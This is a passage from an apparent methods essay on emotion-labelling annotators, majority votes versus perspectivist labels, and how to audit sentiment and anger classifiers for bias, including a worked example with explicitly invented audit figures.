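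The Chinese persona scored 0.67 on Chinese descriptions, five points above the average persona. The difference amounts to about 17 of the 350 texts. The low scores for China may reflect different emotional norms, but vague descriptions or poor translations could also explain them.

One reason the benefit is small may be that annotators' recorded traits only weakly predict how each annotator reads a text, as Hu and Collier found. Even a perfect imitation of a group would therefore change few labels.

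Political personas had a larger effect on He and colleagues' models. On COVID-19, 8 of the 12 instruction-tuned models became more similar to the group they were imitating. But all 12 remained closer to liberals, even when imitating conservatives. Conservative personas tended to bring models closer to both groups, because they replaced some of the models' usual optimism with negative emotions. The prompt seems to have done more to correct this excess optimism than to make the models' emotions match those of conservatives in particular.

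Persona prompts can help a researcher see how easily a label changes. They are a poor substitute for annotators from the group the persona represents, because the model's labels may reflect a stereotype of the group instead of how its members would read the text.

### Good labels and shared errors

The strongest practical argument for model labels is their low cost. In Niu and colleagues' study, people took about 25 seconds to label a comment using a list of 30 emotions. At the roughly $11.60 an hour the researchers paid for a related task, each label would cost about 8 cents. At that rate, human annotators would have cost about $38,000 for the 472,500 labels in Turdubaeva and Lee's experiment, and recruiting them from 15 countries would have added to the work.

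Model labels can also be good. Li and colleagues found that models matched writers' own labels better than other people did, although this advantage may not extend to every group, given GPT-4o-mini's mistakes on AAVE. Niu and colleagues had 59 Americans compare GPT-4's labels with the original ones for 990 texts where the two differed. The participants preferred GPT-4's labels 62% of the time overall and 66% of the time for GoEmotions.

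This preference doesn't show that GPT-4 was right. The original GoEmotions annotators were from India, so American evaluators may partly have preferred a more American reading. The ISEAR result is a stronger reason for caution, because the original labels are the emotions that the writers themselves reported. The evaluators still preferred GPT-4's labels 61% of the time, so they often found another emotion more plausible than the one the writer had reported.

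GPT-4 also labelled 260 ISEAR descriptions as sadness where the writer had reported anger, but only 27 as anger where the writer had reported sadness. A researcher studying political anger would need to know about this tendency, but couldn't apply the same correction to every dataset, because the imbalance was slightly reversed in GoEmotions.

A compromise is to let the model assist human annotators. When GPT-4 removed unlikely emotions from the list of 30, people took about 17 seconds per comment instead of 25, and the shorter lists still contained 90% of the labels people had chosen from the full list. Niu and colleagues also tried deleting training comments on which GPT-4 and the annotators completely disagreed. This removed 61% of the GoEmotions training set and improved most test scores. But this method treats every such disagreement as a probable mistake, so it could also delete readings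 common in a community whose norms GPT-4 doesn't share.

The main argument against model labels is that studies using the same model share its errors. Groups of human annotators have biases too, but these partly cancel out across studies. Suppose each group's estimate of the gap in anger between two political camps is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The average of ten studies with independent groups would typically be off by about 1.6 points (5 / √10). If all ten studies used one model with an error of five points, their average would still be off by five points, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look well established.

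Low cost is therefore a good reason to use a model for most of the labels, but not for all of them. If each of the ten studies also paid its own annotators to label a few hundred texts from both camps, it could estimate the model's error for each side separately. This would take a few thousand human labels in total and could reveal errors that more labels from the same model would not, because the model would repeat them.

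## Majority votes, group-specific labels and who should decide

Whether labels come from people or models, someone has to turn several readings of a text into one answer. The argument's second premise is that this step and the choice of annotators favour some people's readings over others'.

Suppose members of group A read a text as angry with probability 0.7 and members of group B with probability 0.2. A researcher draws three annotators at random from a pool and takes a majority vote. If 80% of the pool belongs to group A, the chance p that a random annotator says "angry" is

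0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

If each of the three annotators has a probability p of 0.60 of saying "angry", at least two of them say it with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 65%. If only 20% of the pool belongs to A, p is 0.30 and the text gets the label about 22% of the time. The difference comes entirely from whom the researcher recruited.

The table compares this rule with two others. The middle row is roughly the rule for the tweets that trained SpanEmo.

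| Rule for the label "angry" | Pool is 80% A | Pool is 20% A |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 3 annotators | 65% | 22% |
| At least 2 of 7 annotators | 98% | 67% |
| At least 51 of 101 annotators | 98% | almost 0% |

Hiring more annotators only makes the vote a more reliable record of what a lopsided pool thinks.

Most real groups differ less than A and B do. In the earlier age example, changing the pool from 80% older people to 20% would lower the borderline tweet's chance of being labeled "angry" from 55% to 45%.

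### How well majority labels represent the annotators

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, used kappa to measure how closely each annotator's labels agreed with the majority label. In GoEmotions, most annotators agreed with the majority about equally well on joy, but on disgust 27 of the 82 had a kappa below 0.3. In the sentiment dataset that Biester and colleagues used, more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators also agreed poorly with the majority.

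These scores overstate agreement in one way, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. But low agreement can also come from chance or carelessness. People in the sentiment dataset labelled only about 40 texts each, so some of them would get a low kappa by chance. Chance explains less in GoEmotions, where the average annotator labelled about 2,600 comments. The 27 people may have worked carelessly or had a different idea of disgust, and their kappa scores don't show which.

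The sentiment dataset also records annotators' traits. Average agreement with the majority was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, while differences by gender and politics weren't significant. Scores varied so much within each group that a random White annotator would agree with the majority more than a random Black annotator only about 55% of the time. The gap is also less certain than its p-value of 0.03 suggests, because the test's degrees of freedom imply about 2,390 observations but only 1,481 people took part. If the analysis counted some people more than once, the gap could easily be due to chance.

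In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) found a larger difference in toxicity ratings, which run from 0 to 4. A standard classifier trained on combined ratings missed individual White annotators' ratings by an average of 0.87 points and Black annotators' by 1.12. When the model was also given each annotator's identity in training, the errors fell to 0.60 and 0.65. Random clicking wouldn't become predictable in this way, so Black annotators' ratings apparently followed consistent patterns that the combined labels had hidden, though a pattern could be as simple as a habit of giving high ratings.

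So the second premise is partly right. Some selection is unavoidable, and there is some evidence that it favours White annotators' readings, but that evidence is weak for sentiment and better for toxicity.

### Error, ambiguity and perspective

A dissenting label is worth keeping only if it isn't just a mistake. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes four sources of disagreement: annotators who ignore the instructions, unclear instructions, texts with too little information, and judgements that depend on personal values or feelings. For most purposes, these can be grouped into error, ambiguity and perspective. One example to consider is the post "Well, they finally did it", written on the day of the abortion ruling.

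| Source of disagreement | What happens | Evidence for it | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | An annotator skims the post and picks gratitude | The annotator rejects the label on a second look | Checking the work |
| Ambiguity | The post doesn't reveal whether its writer is pleased | The same person wavers, and context settles the matter | Showing the conversation |
| Perspective | Readers who know the context still disagree about whether it sounds angry | They repeat their labels weeks later, and split the same way on similar posts | Keeping both readings |

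*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. A researcher who asks each annotator only once will mistake some of this inconsistency for differences in perspective. Repeat labels, in which the same annotator labels the same item again, are therefore the most useful evidence for telling the two apart, but few datasets have them.

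Adding annotators can help rule out careless mistakes as the cause of disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research on language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) in which disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings. This makes carelessness a poor explanation, but it doesn't show whether annotators disagreed because the text was ambiguous or because their perspectives differed.

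Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used a dataset that comes closer to separating mistakes from real disagreement. Four annotators had labelled 500 pairs of sentences for inference and explained their labels. Two months later, they judged everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. The analysis implies that a typical annotator departed from the consensus on about 18% of labels but later rejected only about 7% of their own. Annotators apparently did not consider many of their dissenting labels to be mistakes. With only four annotators, however, the rate at which they rejected their own labels could be anywhere from 2% to 21%.

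Whether annotators departed from the consensus depended more on the sentence than on the annotator, which suggests that the sentences were ambiguous. Whether they rejected their own labels depended almost entirely on the annotator. Another analysis of the same dataset, *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), found that one annotator chose "neutral" more often than the others. A habit like this can be stable without reflecting how the annotator interprets any particular text, so consistency alone doesn't prove that a label reflects a perspective.

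Error also seems to be a minor cause of disagreement when people compare chatbots' answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two such datasets that found disagreement in over 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of these cases to pure error. Emotion labels may differ, and testing this would require the same use of explanations and delayed second judgements.

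### Ways to keep the disagreement

Perspectivism is the view that patterned disagreement between annotators should be kept as information rather than removed as noise. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) describes a weak and a strong version. Weak perspectivists collect several people's labels for each text but then combine them into one. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels when they train or test a model. By this definition, the standard GoEmotions training set is weakly perspectivist, though anyone can use the individual labels to follow the strong version.

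Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, adds that the weak version assumes one correct answer, while the strong version allows several valid ones. Either assumption can hold whichever procedure a researcher uses. Whether a writer felt angry has one answer even if the researcher keeps every reader's guess, while how angry the post sounds may have a different answer for each reader. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because two different labels can both be right, as when a post expresses both anger and grief.

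The simplest strong method trains the model on label distributions. If three of five annotators mark anger, a majority vote sets the target at 1, and training pushes the model's probability towards 1. With a label distribution, the target is 0.6 and the penalty is

−0.6 log(p) − 0.4 log(1 − p)

The penalty is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is about 0.67. It rises to 0.98 for a more confident prediction of 0.9, so training makes the model's predictions less confident where the annotators were split.

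The votes of five annotators give only a rough estimate of what a population thinks. Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data*, consider the usual 3 to 10 annotators per text far too few. They group similar texts, pool the labels within each group, and train the model on each label's share of the pool. They also examined Facebook posts with an average of 862 reactions, such as "angry", "sad" and "haha". Of the 100 posts with the most divided reactions, 26 were about Donald Trump and 26 about other politics, compared with only one political post among the 100 least divided. Reactions mostly record the emotions posts evoke in readers, but a single label would clearly lose a lot of information about political posts.

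A distribution doesn't record who disagreed with whom. To keep this information, developers can give a model one output per annotator or group. The outputs share the layers that process the text, but each has its own final layer, trained only on that annotator's or group's labels. In the voting example, an ideal model would output 0.7 for group A and 0.2 for group B. Separate outputs become impractical when there are thousands of annotators who each labelled a few texts. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces the number of outputs by grouping annotators who label alike, whatever their demographics.

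Another way to handle large pools of annotators is to give each person an annotator embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts to capture their labeling habits. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines this embedding with the model's representation of the text and adds a second embedding based on the labels the person gave to other texts.

For example, one sentence in the sentiment dataset describes readers "blatantly discriminated against because they're older". On a scale from −2 to 2, four annotators rated it −1, 0, −2 and −2. A model given only the text predicted −1 for all four. The model with both embeddings predicted −1, 0, −1 and −2.

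The table shows how often a BERT model predicted an annotator's exact label. Deng and colleagues reduced GoEmotions to four broad labels.

| Dataset and annotators | Text only | Text and both embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, known annotators | 63.0% | 69.9% |
| GoEmotions, new annotators | 62.9% | 62.0% |
| Sentiment, known annotators | 47.1% | 64.6% |
| Sentiment, new annotators | 43.9% | 37.9% |

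The embeddings helped only with people whose labels the model had already seen. They are a good way to preserve how existing annotators interpret a text, but they don't show how people outside that group would interpret it.

Jury learning, Gordon and colleagues' method, lets the user choose the panel. The user fills twelve seats by trait, for example with six women and six men, and the program then:

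1. draws 100 juries at random from the annotators who fit the seats;
2. predicts how each juror would rate the text;
3. averages the ratings within each jury;
4. reports the median jury's rating and how often other juries would have decided differently.

The average error in predicting one annotator's toxicity rating was 0.90 points with a standard classifier, 0.81 with a model given only annotators' traits, and 0.61 when that model was also given their identities. Most of the improvement came from information about who the individual annotators were.

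Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to compose juries. The 16 usable juries changed about 14% of a standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. This may overstate the effect of the moderators' choices, because the juries ran on a different model from the standard classifier. Running the jury model with a panel that mirrored the original annotators would give a fairer baseline.

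### How well can models predict individual readings?

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 15 teams predicted label distributions, individual annotators' labels, or both. The texts came from datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and language inference. The overall winner, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt and had it predict that person's label for a new text.

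On sarcasm, the winner's predictions were off by about 16% of the scale, compared with 24% for always guessing the most common answer. On irony, the winner was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer, which no other team significantly beat. Annotators' past labels greatly improved Opt-ICL's predictions, while their demographics made almost no difference. Nationality and ethnicity did help one team's smaller model. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions about new people.

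### Political images and their audiences

Sirotkina's study offers better evidence about political groups, but it concerns images, not text. It uses about 82,000 ratings that 5,575 US adults gave to 1,264 images between 2022 and 2025. The images are about immigration, guns, abortion, LGBT+ rights and the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. People rated them on a seven-point attitude scale, which measures something closer to stance than to emotion.

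Sirotkina trained a separate classifier for each of 112 comparisons, such as Democrats with Republicans, to predict from an image whether one group would rate it substantially higher than the other. Accuracy on the harder of the two outcomes was 69% for party and 79% for ideology, where guessing would give 50%. For demographic traits such as age and gender, it was only 50% to 58%. An extended model that also learned from individual ratings and traits reached 69% for age and 62% for gender.

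The results for demographic groups were weaker partly because the gaps between those groups were unstable. When Sirotkina split respondents into random halves, the party gaps in the two halves correlated at 0.74, but the gender gaps at only 0.20. For political material, recording annotators' politics is therefore probably more useful than recording their gender.

Sirotkina then used the classifiers to reanalyse two earlier studies. Andreu Casas and Nora Webb Williams had found that Black Lives Matter images received more retweets if they evoked enthusiasm or fear, and fewer if they evoked sadness. In Sirotkina's reanalysis, enthusiasm had a stronger effect for images likely to appeal more to Democratic women than to Republican men, while fear and disgust had stronger effects for images likely to appeal more to Republican men. Sirotkina infers that enthusiasm mobilises sympathetic audiences.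 But the analysis doesn't identify who retweeted the images, and images that appeal to different groups also differ in content, which could explain the pattern.

The other study had linked fire and police in protest images to higher ratings of violence, and protest signs to lower ones. Sirotkina found that images likely to appeal more to Republicans had higher violence ratings (r = 0.42), which doesn't contradict the original result. Sirotkina acknowledges that the dataset can't show whether Democrats and Republicans see different amounts of violence in the same image, because it doesn't record the raters' politics.

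Sirotkina also cites a more direct test of the labels, a 2026 study by Webb Williams and colleagues. Its results on protest mobilisation depended on whether Democrats or Republicans, or men or women, had labelled the images.

### Whose reading should count?

Someone still has to choose which readings to use. Of the 16 moderators whose juries Gordon and colleagues analysed, 13 wanted diversity or fairness, 10 favoured groups that the sample comments targeted, and 7 cited relevant experience or knowledge. These reasons can lead to quite different juries.

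Members of a writer's community know how the community normally uses words, which is why Dorn and colleagues let AAVE speakers set the reference labels for AAVE-dense tweets. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which insiders and academics labelled gang-related language differently. But insiders can judge their own group too generously. Members of a racist forum might label abuse as good-humoured banter, and they could be right that the writer was in a good mood.

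The audience has the best claim to decide the label if the question is how a message comes across, since the writer's good intentions don't change how readers take it. However, public posts reach people the writer never had in mind, and a hostile audience could label almost any writer angry.

A random sample of the general public gives everyone's reading equal weight, and nobody can fill it with annotators who share their views. This makes it attractive to a government body that answers to all citizens. But a random sample also gives small groups little influence, even over the texts they understand best. If a group makes up 13% of the population, its members will form a majority on only about 5% of randomly drawn three-person panels.

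People affected by a decision have to live with its mistakes and may notice things that others miss, but it can be hard to say who is affected. If a platform hides angry posts about abortion, it affects both the writers, who lose readers, and the people the posts attack. These two groups may want opposite labels. Both also have a stake in the outcome, which is normally a reason to keep someone off a jury.

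Experts can apply a definition consistently and explain their decisions. Basile and colleagues point out that on complex cases most annotators can be wrong and the real experts in the minority. This argument is persuasive in medicine, where later tests can sometimes show who was right. With emotion, the closest equivalent to such a test is the writer's own account. Training experts to agree may also only spread the trainer's habits.

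Whose labels to use depends on the claim being made. If the claim is about what writers felt, no group has a right to set the standard, and the best annotators are those whose labels most closely match the writers' own on a test sample.

Decisions about people's posts also involve how much anger a site should tolerate. The people affected should have a say in that, alongside everyone else who must follow the rule. Gordon and colleagues describe one compromise, in which a site reserves four of twelve jury seats for the group that a news topic concerns.

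### Stereotypes and the need for one answer

Group-specific labels can stereotype the people they are meant to represent. In the voting example, 30% of group A don't read the text as angry, so "group A finds this angry" misdescribes them. Xu and Jurgens warn against inferring an individual's reading from a group's, a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. Such inferences are unreliable because demographic traits explain little of the variation in labels. Maurer and colleagues suggest that much of this variation comes from individuals reacting differently to particular texts.

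Gordon and colleagues respond by modelling individuals and showing where each juror falls within the group. This helps, but when a user fills a seat with "a Black woman", one person's ratings still stand for many people's. Reporting the shares, here 70% and 20%, with the number of annotators behind each would be safer. Even then, collecting data on traits such as sexual orientation puts annotators' privacy at risk.

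Another objection to group-specific labels is that a decision needs one answer. A platform, for example, must either hide a post or leave it up. But a researcher measuring public anger can draw a separate chart from each group's labels. If the same political camp looks angrier in every chart, the annotators' disagreement doesn't affect that conclusion. If the order reverses, the researcher should report that the answer depends on whose labels are used.

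A platform can keep the two groups' readings separate until it has to act, then apply a published rule. If it hides a post only when most members of each group find it angry, the text in the example stays up. If a majority of either group is enough, the text is hidden. A simple majority vote also produces a decision, but that decision depends on whom the developer happened to recruit.

Gordon and colleagues worry that a company could avoid blame by presenting its own policy as the jury's verdict. They argue that the organisation using the classifier remains responsible for the decision.

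## How to audit a classifier for its annotators' norms

An organisation that answers for its classifier's decisions should find out whether the classifier treats some groups, topics or dialects differently. Anyone who plans to repair the classifier also needs to know whether its annotators are the cause, which requires a different test.

| Test | What the auditor does | Does it reveal different treatment? | Does it reveal whether annotators are the cause? |
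|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Changes one word or name and compares the scores | Yes, of people and topics that a text mentions | No |
| Error rates by group | Compares the classifier's labels with those of writers or their community | Yes, of writers, dialects and political camps | No |
| Agreement with annotator groups | Compares the classifier's labels with each group's | It suggests whose reading the classifier is closest to | It gives only a hint |
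| Retraining | Trains copies on the same texts with different groups' labels | No | Yes |
| Relabelling | Has a second pool label some of the training texts | No | It shows whether the choice of pool could matter |

### Changing one word

The audit of Polish politicians' names was a substitution test, as was an earlier audit concerning age. In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018) took 121 sentences containing "old", "older" or "oldest" from a community of older bloggers who challenged negative views of ageing. They replaced these words with "young", "younger" or "youngest" and ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools, including lexicons such as VADER. A sentence about an old guy standing a few feet from the tide line scored less positively than the same sentence about a young guy.

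The odds of scoring positive rather than neutral were 66% higher for the "young" sentences than for the "old" ones. For example, if 43% of the "old" sentences scored positive and the rest neutral, about 56% of the "young" ones would score positive. Díaz and colleagues present this as a result for all the tools, but their statistical model has separate terms for different kinds of tool, so the 66% strictly applies to lexicons that their makers hadn't validated on social media. For the comparable tools that learn from example texts, the same model implies almost no difference (1.66 × 0.59 ≈ 0.98). When tested individually, only 4 of the 15 tools significantly favoured the "young" sentences, and 3 of those were lexicons.

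To find the source of the bias, the researchers also trained a simple classifier on more than a million tweets and tested it on 169 pairs of sentences. On average, the probability it gave to positive sentiment was 0.067 higher for the "young" version than for the "old" one. When they removed the 13,781 training tweets containing "old" or "young", the gap fell to 0.006. They concluded that the bias came from the labels of those tweets.

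This result isn't evidence of annotator bias, because a program labelled the tweets by their emoticons. The classifier scored a text only by the words it contained. If "old" never appeared in training, the word couldn't affect its scores, so the gap was almost certain to disappear whether or not the labels were fair.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, ran a larger test on 219 entries to the competition that also produced SpanEmo's training tweets. They generated 8,640 sentences from 11 templates, pairing "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", for example, with the same sentence about "my dad". Between 73% and 86% of the systems, depending on the emotion, consistently scored one gender higher. The typical difference was at most 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, but the largest for a single pair was 0.34. Most systems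 also found more anger, fear and sadness in sentences with names common among African Americans, such as Latisha, than in those with names such as Amanda.

A system's scores can change with gender even when the system shows no significant bias on average. For anger, the scores of the 12 systems with no significant gender difference changed by about 0.04 when the gender changed, roughly twice as much as those of the other systems, but the increases and decreases cancelled out. An auditor should therefore report the typical size of the changes as well as their average.

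Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave the cause of the racial pattern open, but a basic system trained only on the competition's labelled tweets showed racial differences of less than 0.002, in the opposite direction to most other systems. The pattern therefore probably came from the word lists and pretrained components that the teams added, not from the people who labelled the tweets.

### Substitution tests of newer models

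The systems in both 2018 studies are outdated, but the same test works on current language models. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) swapped the gender in 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs and asked six models which of 26 emotions each person felt. They report that GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Llama were biased on at least one emotion, while GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama were not. But only 4 of 155 tests were significant, fewer than the roughly 8 expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. No model came close to a significant difference for anger.

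The study may still have missed real differences, because its test did not pair the two versions of each description. Suppose that, out of 1,000 descriptions, a model finds anger in both versions of 200, only in the man's version of 40, and only in the woman's version of 20. The totals are 240 for the man and 220 for the woman, a difference that would not be significant under the study's test (p ≈ 0.3). A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the 60 descriptions where the label changed. A split of 40 to 20 is unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.01).

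A label can also change because the model reacts to any rewording. When Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. It changed its answer 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence. Without the paraphrase result, the 14.9% would look like strong evidence of gender bias.

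Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each substitution with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study this way, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, about as many as expected by chance. The method also confirmed a bias in models that guessed people's occupations from short biographies, where gender had a clear effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

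They also advise comparing the model's probabilities as well as its final labels. A drop in the probability of anger from 0.95 to 0.85 leaves the label unchanged, but a consistent drop of that kind across thousands of sentences is evidence of bias.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) covers 24 model configurations, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Although it concerns medicine, its design would suit an emotion audit. The same patient appears under eight identities in otherwise identical prompts. In one condition the prompt states the patient's race and sex, and in another only the name suggests them. Comparing the two is useful because a name can also suggest age or social class.

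### Test sentences that mislead

Some substitutions change more than the auditor intended. In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) cite an older test set that paired a crude insult about Asian drivers' eyes with a version that replaced "Asian" with "White". The second sentence makes no sense, so a difference between the two scores proves little. Díaz and colleagues had a similar problem in another experiment, where a program generated "older" and "younger" versions of common adjectives. For "stubborn" it produced "obstinate" and "courageous", which a good sentiment tool should score differently.

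Templates avoid such accidents but don't sound much like real posts. Kardkovács and colleagues therefore had language models write the test sentences. Between 78% and 93% of the first drafts were positive, so the researchers had to ask for negative versions. An auditor checking whether a classifier wrongly labels sentences as angry would need to watch for this skew, because a classifier is unlikely to make that mistake on cheerful sentences.

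There is some evidence that artificial sentences give realistic results. In their audit of names in 16 language models, Elbouanani and colleagues compared bias scores from generated sentences with scores from news articles, tweets and other real texts. For two versions of Llama 3, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. But they had used GPT-5.1 to rewrite real sentences that revealed details such as the person's gender, so the high correlations are less reassuring about slang and sarcasm than about edited prose.

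### Comparing errors on different writers' posts

A substitution test covers the people a text mentions, not the person who wrote it. Changing "he" to "she" wouldn't have revealed that classifiers miss more of men's emotions, because a lonely man's post might not mention his gender. Dialect is also hard to test by changing one word. For these cases, the auditor needs real posts from each group and labels good enough to serve as a standard.

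Smirnov and colleagues used the writers' own mood tags, and Dorn and colleagues used labels from AAVE speakers. The better choice of labels depends on the claim. The auditor then calculates recall and the false positive rate for each group, using the same cut-off as the classifier's users.

Annotators in an audit should also be able to answer that they can't tell which emotion a post expresses. Otherwise, they may label a post "neutral" because they are unsure, and if the classifier labels it angry, that will count as a false positive even if the writer was angry. Li and colleagues offered "unrecognizable" as an answer separate from "neutral".

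### Testing whether the annotators are responsible

An auditor can next check which group of annotators the classifier agrees with most. The result is easy to misread, because a classifier will tend to agree less with a group whose members disagree more among themselves. Suppose young annotators' ratings correlate with each other at 0.60 and older annotators' at 0.50. If the classifier's ratings correlate with individual young annotators' at 0.50, the greater disagreement among older annotators would by itself lower its correlation with them to about 0.46 (0.50 × √(0.50 / 0.60)). A gap of that size is therefore not evidence that the classifier encodes young people's norms.

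Even a larger gap wouldn't show what caused it. In the dialect audit, the models' anger predictions matched the labels of outsiders more closely than those of AAVE speakers, although none of the models had been trained on those outsiders' labels.

An auditor can test directly for annotators' norms by retraining the classifier on the same texts with different labels. A different experiment by Herbert and colleagues shows why the texts should stay the same. They trained one copy of Mistral on 200 captions about women and another on 200 about men, then had both label 1,000 captions that didn't specify gender. The copy trained on captions about women assigned "suffering" 79 times and "fear" 23 times, while the other assigned them 20 and 59 times. This could be because annotators judged women and men differently, or because the two sets of photographs showed different scenes.

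For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues had three pools of American annotators label the same 25,500 news comments for toxicity. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and one was neither, and each comment got five ratings from each pool. The researchers then trained models on each pool's labels. They also published all 382,500 annotations, so anyone can repeat the comparison with a newer model.

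Training the models takes little compute. *Beyond Majority Voting* estimates that training separate models for all 11 annotators of a Nigerian Pidgin dataset would take 35 minutes on one graphics processor. Labeling is most of the work, so it is worth having a second pool of annotators relabel a sample of the training texts before relabeling them all. If the two pools label the sample alike, replacing one pool's labels with the other's is unlikely to change the model much.

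Two annotator pools can produce equal totals and still label individual comments differently. In Goyal and colleagues' data, the African American pool and the comparison pool were about equally likely to call comments toxic, but their average ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of the comments. The disagreements went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the totals.

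Some of that 12.4% is probably noise. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two random groups of five from the same pool would also differ by a point or more on over a tenth of comments. An auditor can measure that noise by splitting one pool at random and comparing the halves. Like Yang and colleagues' paraphrases, this comparison shows how much difference to expect when nothing relevant has changed.

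Noise may not explain all of the disagreement between the pools. Of the comments with large disagreements, 71% mentioned one of the identity groups, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages were identical. But comments that mention these groups may also divide people within each pool. Splitting the annotators at random would show whether they do.

### Auditing a classifier of abortion posts

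Suppose a newspaper wants to use an existing anger classifier to compare how angry supporters and opponents of abortion rights are online. The editor worries that the classifier may label one side's posts as angry too readily. The auditor first decides how large a difference in false positive rates would matter. In this case, the audit should be able to detect a difference between 25% for one camp and 35% for the other.

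The number of non-angry posts needed from each camp is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the rates are really equal. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With 0.25 and 0.35, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.415 / 0.01, or about 325, and a slightly more exact version gives about 330. To detect 25% against 30%, the auditor would need about 1,250.

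Angry posts can't produce false positives, so the auditor has to collect more than 330 posts from each camp. If about 40% are angry, 550 should leave enough that aren't. The auditor draws them at random from the same weeks, takes only one per writer, and has people check each writer's stance. The auditor should do this before running the classifier, because choosing posts it has already labeled angry would distort the error rates.

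Five supporters and five opponents of abortion rights then label every post as angry, not angry or impossible to tell. The 11,000 labels would cost about $900 at 8 cents each, the rate implied by Niu and colleagues' figures.

Using both camps matters because the choice of reference group can change the result. The auditor takes a majority vote within each camp and, before seeing any results, chooses a main standard. In this audit, a post counts as non-angry if neither camp's majority finds anger in it. These are invented results:

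| Who decides that a post isn't angry | False positives in supporters' posts | False positives in opponents' posts | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps | 83 of 330 (25%) | 116 of 330 (35%) | 10 points (3 to 17) |
| Supporters | 123 of 390 (32%) | 126 of 350 (36%) | 4 points (−2 to 11) |
| Opponents | 93 of 350 (27%) | 156 of 390 (40%) | 13 points (7 to 20) |

By every standard, the classifier wrongly labels opponents' posts as angry more often than supporters' posts, though by the supporters' standard the difference could be due to chance. The newspaper can say that the classifier probably exaggerates opponents' anger relative to supporters', but not by exactly how much. Where possible, some writers should also label their own posts, since both sides could misread a post in the same way.

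If 40% of each camp's posts were really angry and the classifier found the same share of those posts in both camps, a ten-point gap in false positive rates would make opponents look six points angrier in the newspaper's chart.

To see whether the original annotators caused this, the auditor has three supporters and three opponents relabel each of 5,000 training posts. These 30,000 labels would cost about $2,400. The auditor then trains one version of the classifier on the original labels for those posts, one on the supporters' labels and one on the opponents', changing nothing else. It also helps to train versions on labels from random halves of the new annotators, with both camps in each half, to see how much the gap varies by chance.

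Suppose the gap is ten points with the original labels, eleven with the supporters' and four with the opponents', while the random halves differ by only a point or two. The choice of labels then affects the gap, and the original labels produce nearly the same gap as the supporters'. The original annotators' readings would be a likely cause, even if nobody had recorded their politics. If the gap stayed near ten whichever labels the auditor used, hiring different annotators would not narrow it.

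### When the posts themselves differ

A gap in error rates can also arise because the two camps write differently. Opponents of abortion may use words for killing more often, including in calm posts about doctrine or law. Suppose half of opponents' non-angry posts contain such a word, compared with a fifth of supporters'. If the classifier labels as angry 50% of the non-angry posts that contain such a word and 20% of those that don't, regardless of who wrote them, its false positive rates would be 35% for opponents and 26% for supporters.

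The classifier in this example applies the same rule to everyone, but the newspaper's chart would be just as wrong. To fix this classifier, the developers would need more training examples of calm posts about killing, and changing the mix of annotators might not help. An auditor can look for this problem by comparing posts that contain the same kinds of words, or posts that people rated as equally close to anger.

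However, the comparison shouldn't remove every difference in wording. If an audit compares only posts with equal amounts of swearing, it could hide the fact that the classifier mislabels friendly swearing as anger, which would still affect the people who swear that way.

### Closed models and new versions

Outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial language model on other people's labels, which is the test that would best identify the cause of its errors. They can still measure the errors and compare the model's labels with those of different annotator groups, but privacy can rule out even these simpler tests. Smirnov and colleagues didn't send TalkLife users' posts to outside services, so they audited only models they could run themselves. It's still an open question whether larger commercial models also miss more of men's emotions.

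An audit also covers only the version tested. Herbert and colleagues' results for GPT-5 mini don't apply to GPT-6 Luna, and a provider may update a model without changing the name its customers use. The newspaper should record the model's exact version, its prompt and the date. It should also keep the 1,100 labelled posts off the internet, where a developer could collect them as training data, and test any new version on them before publishing a chart made with it.

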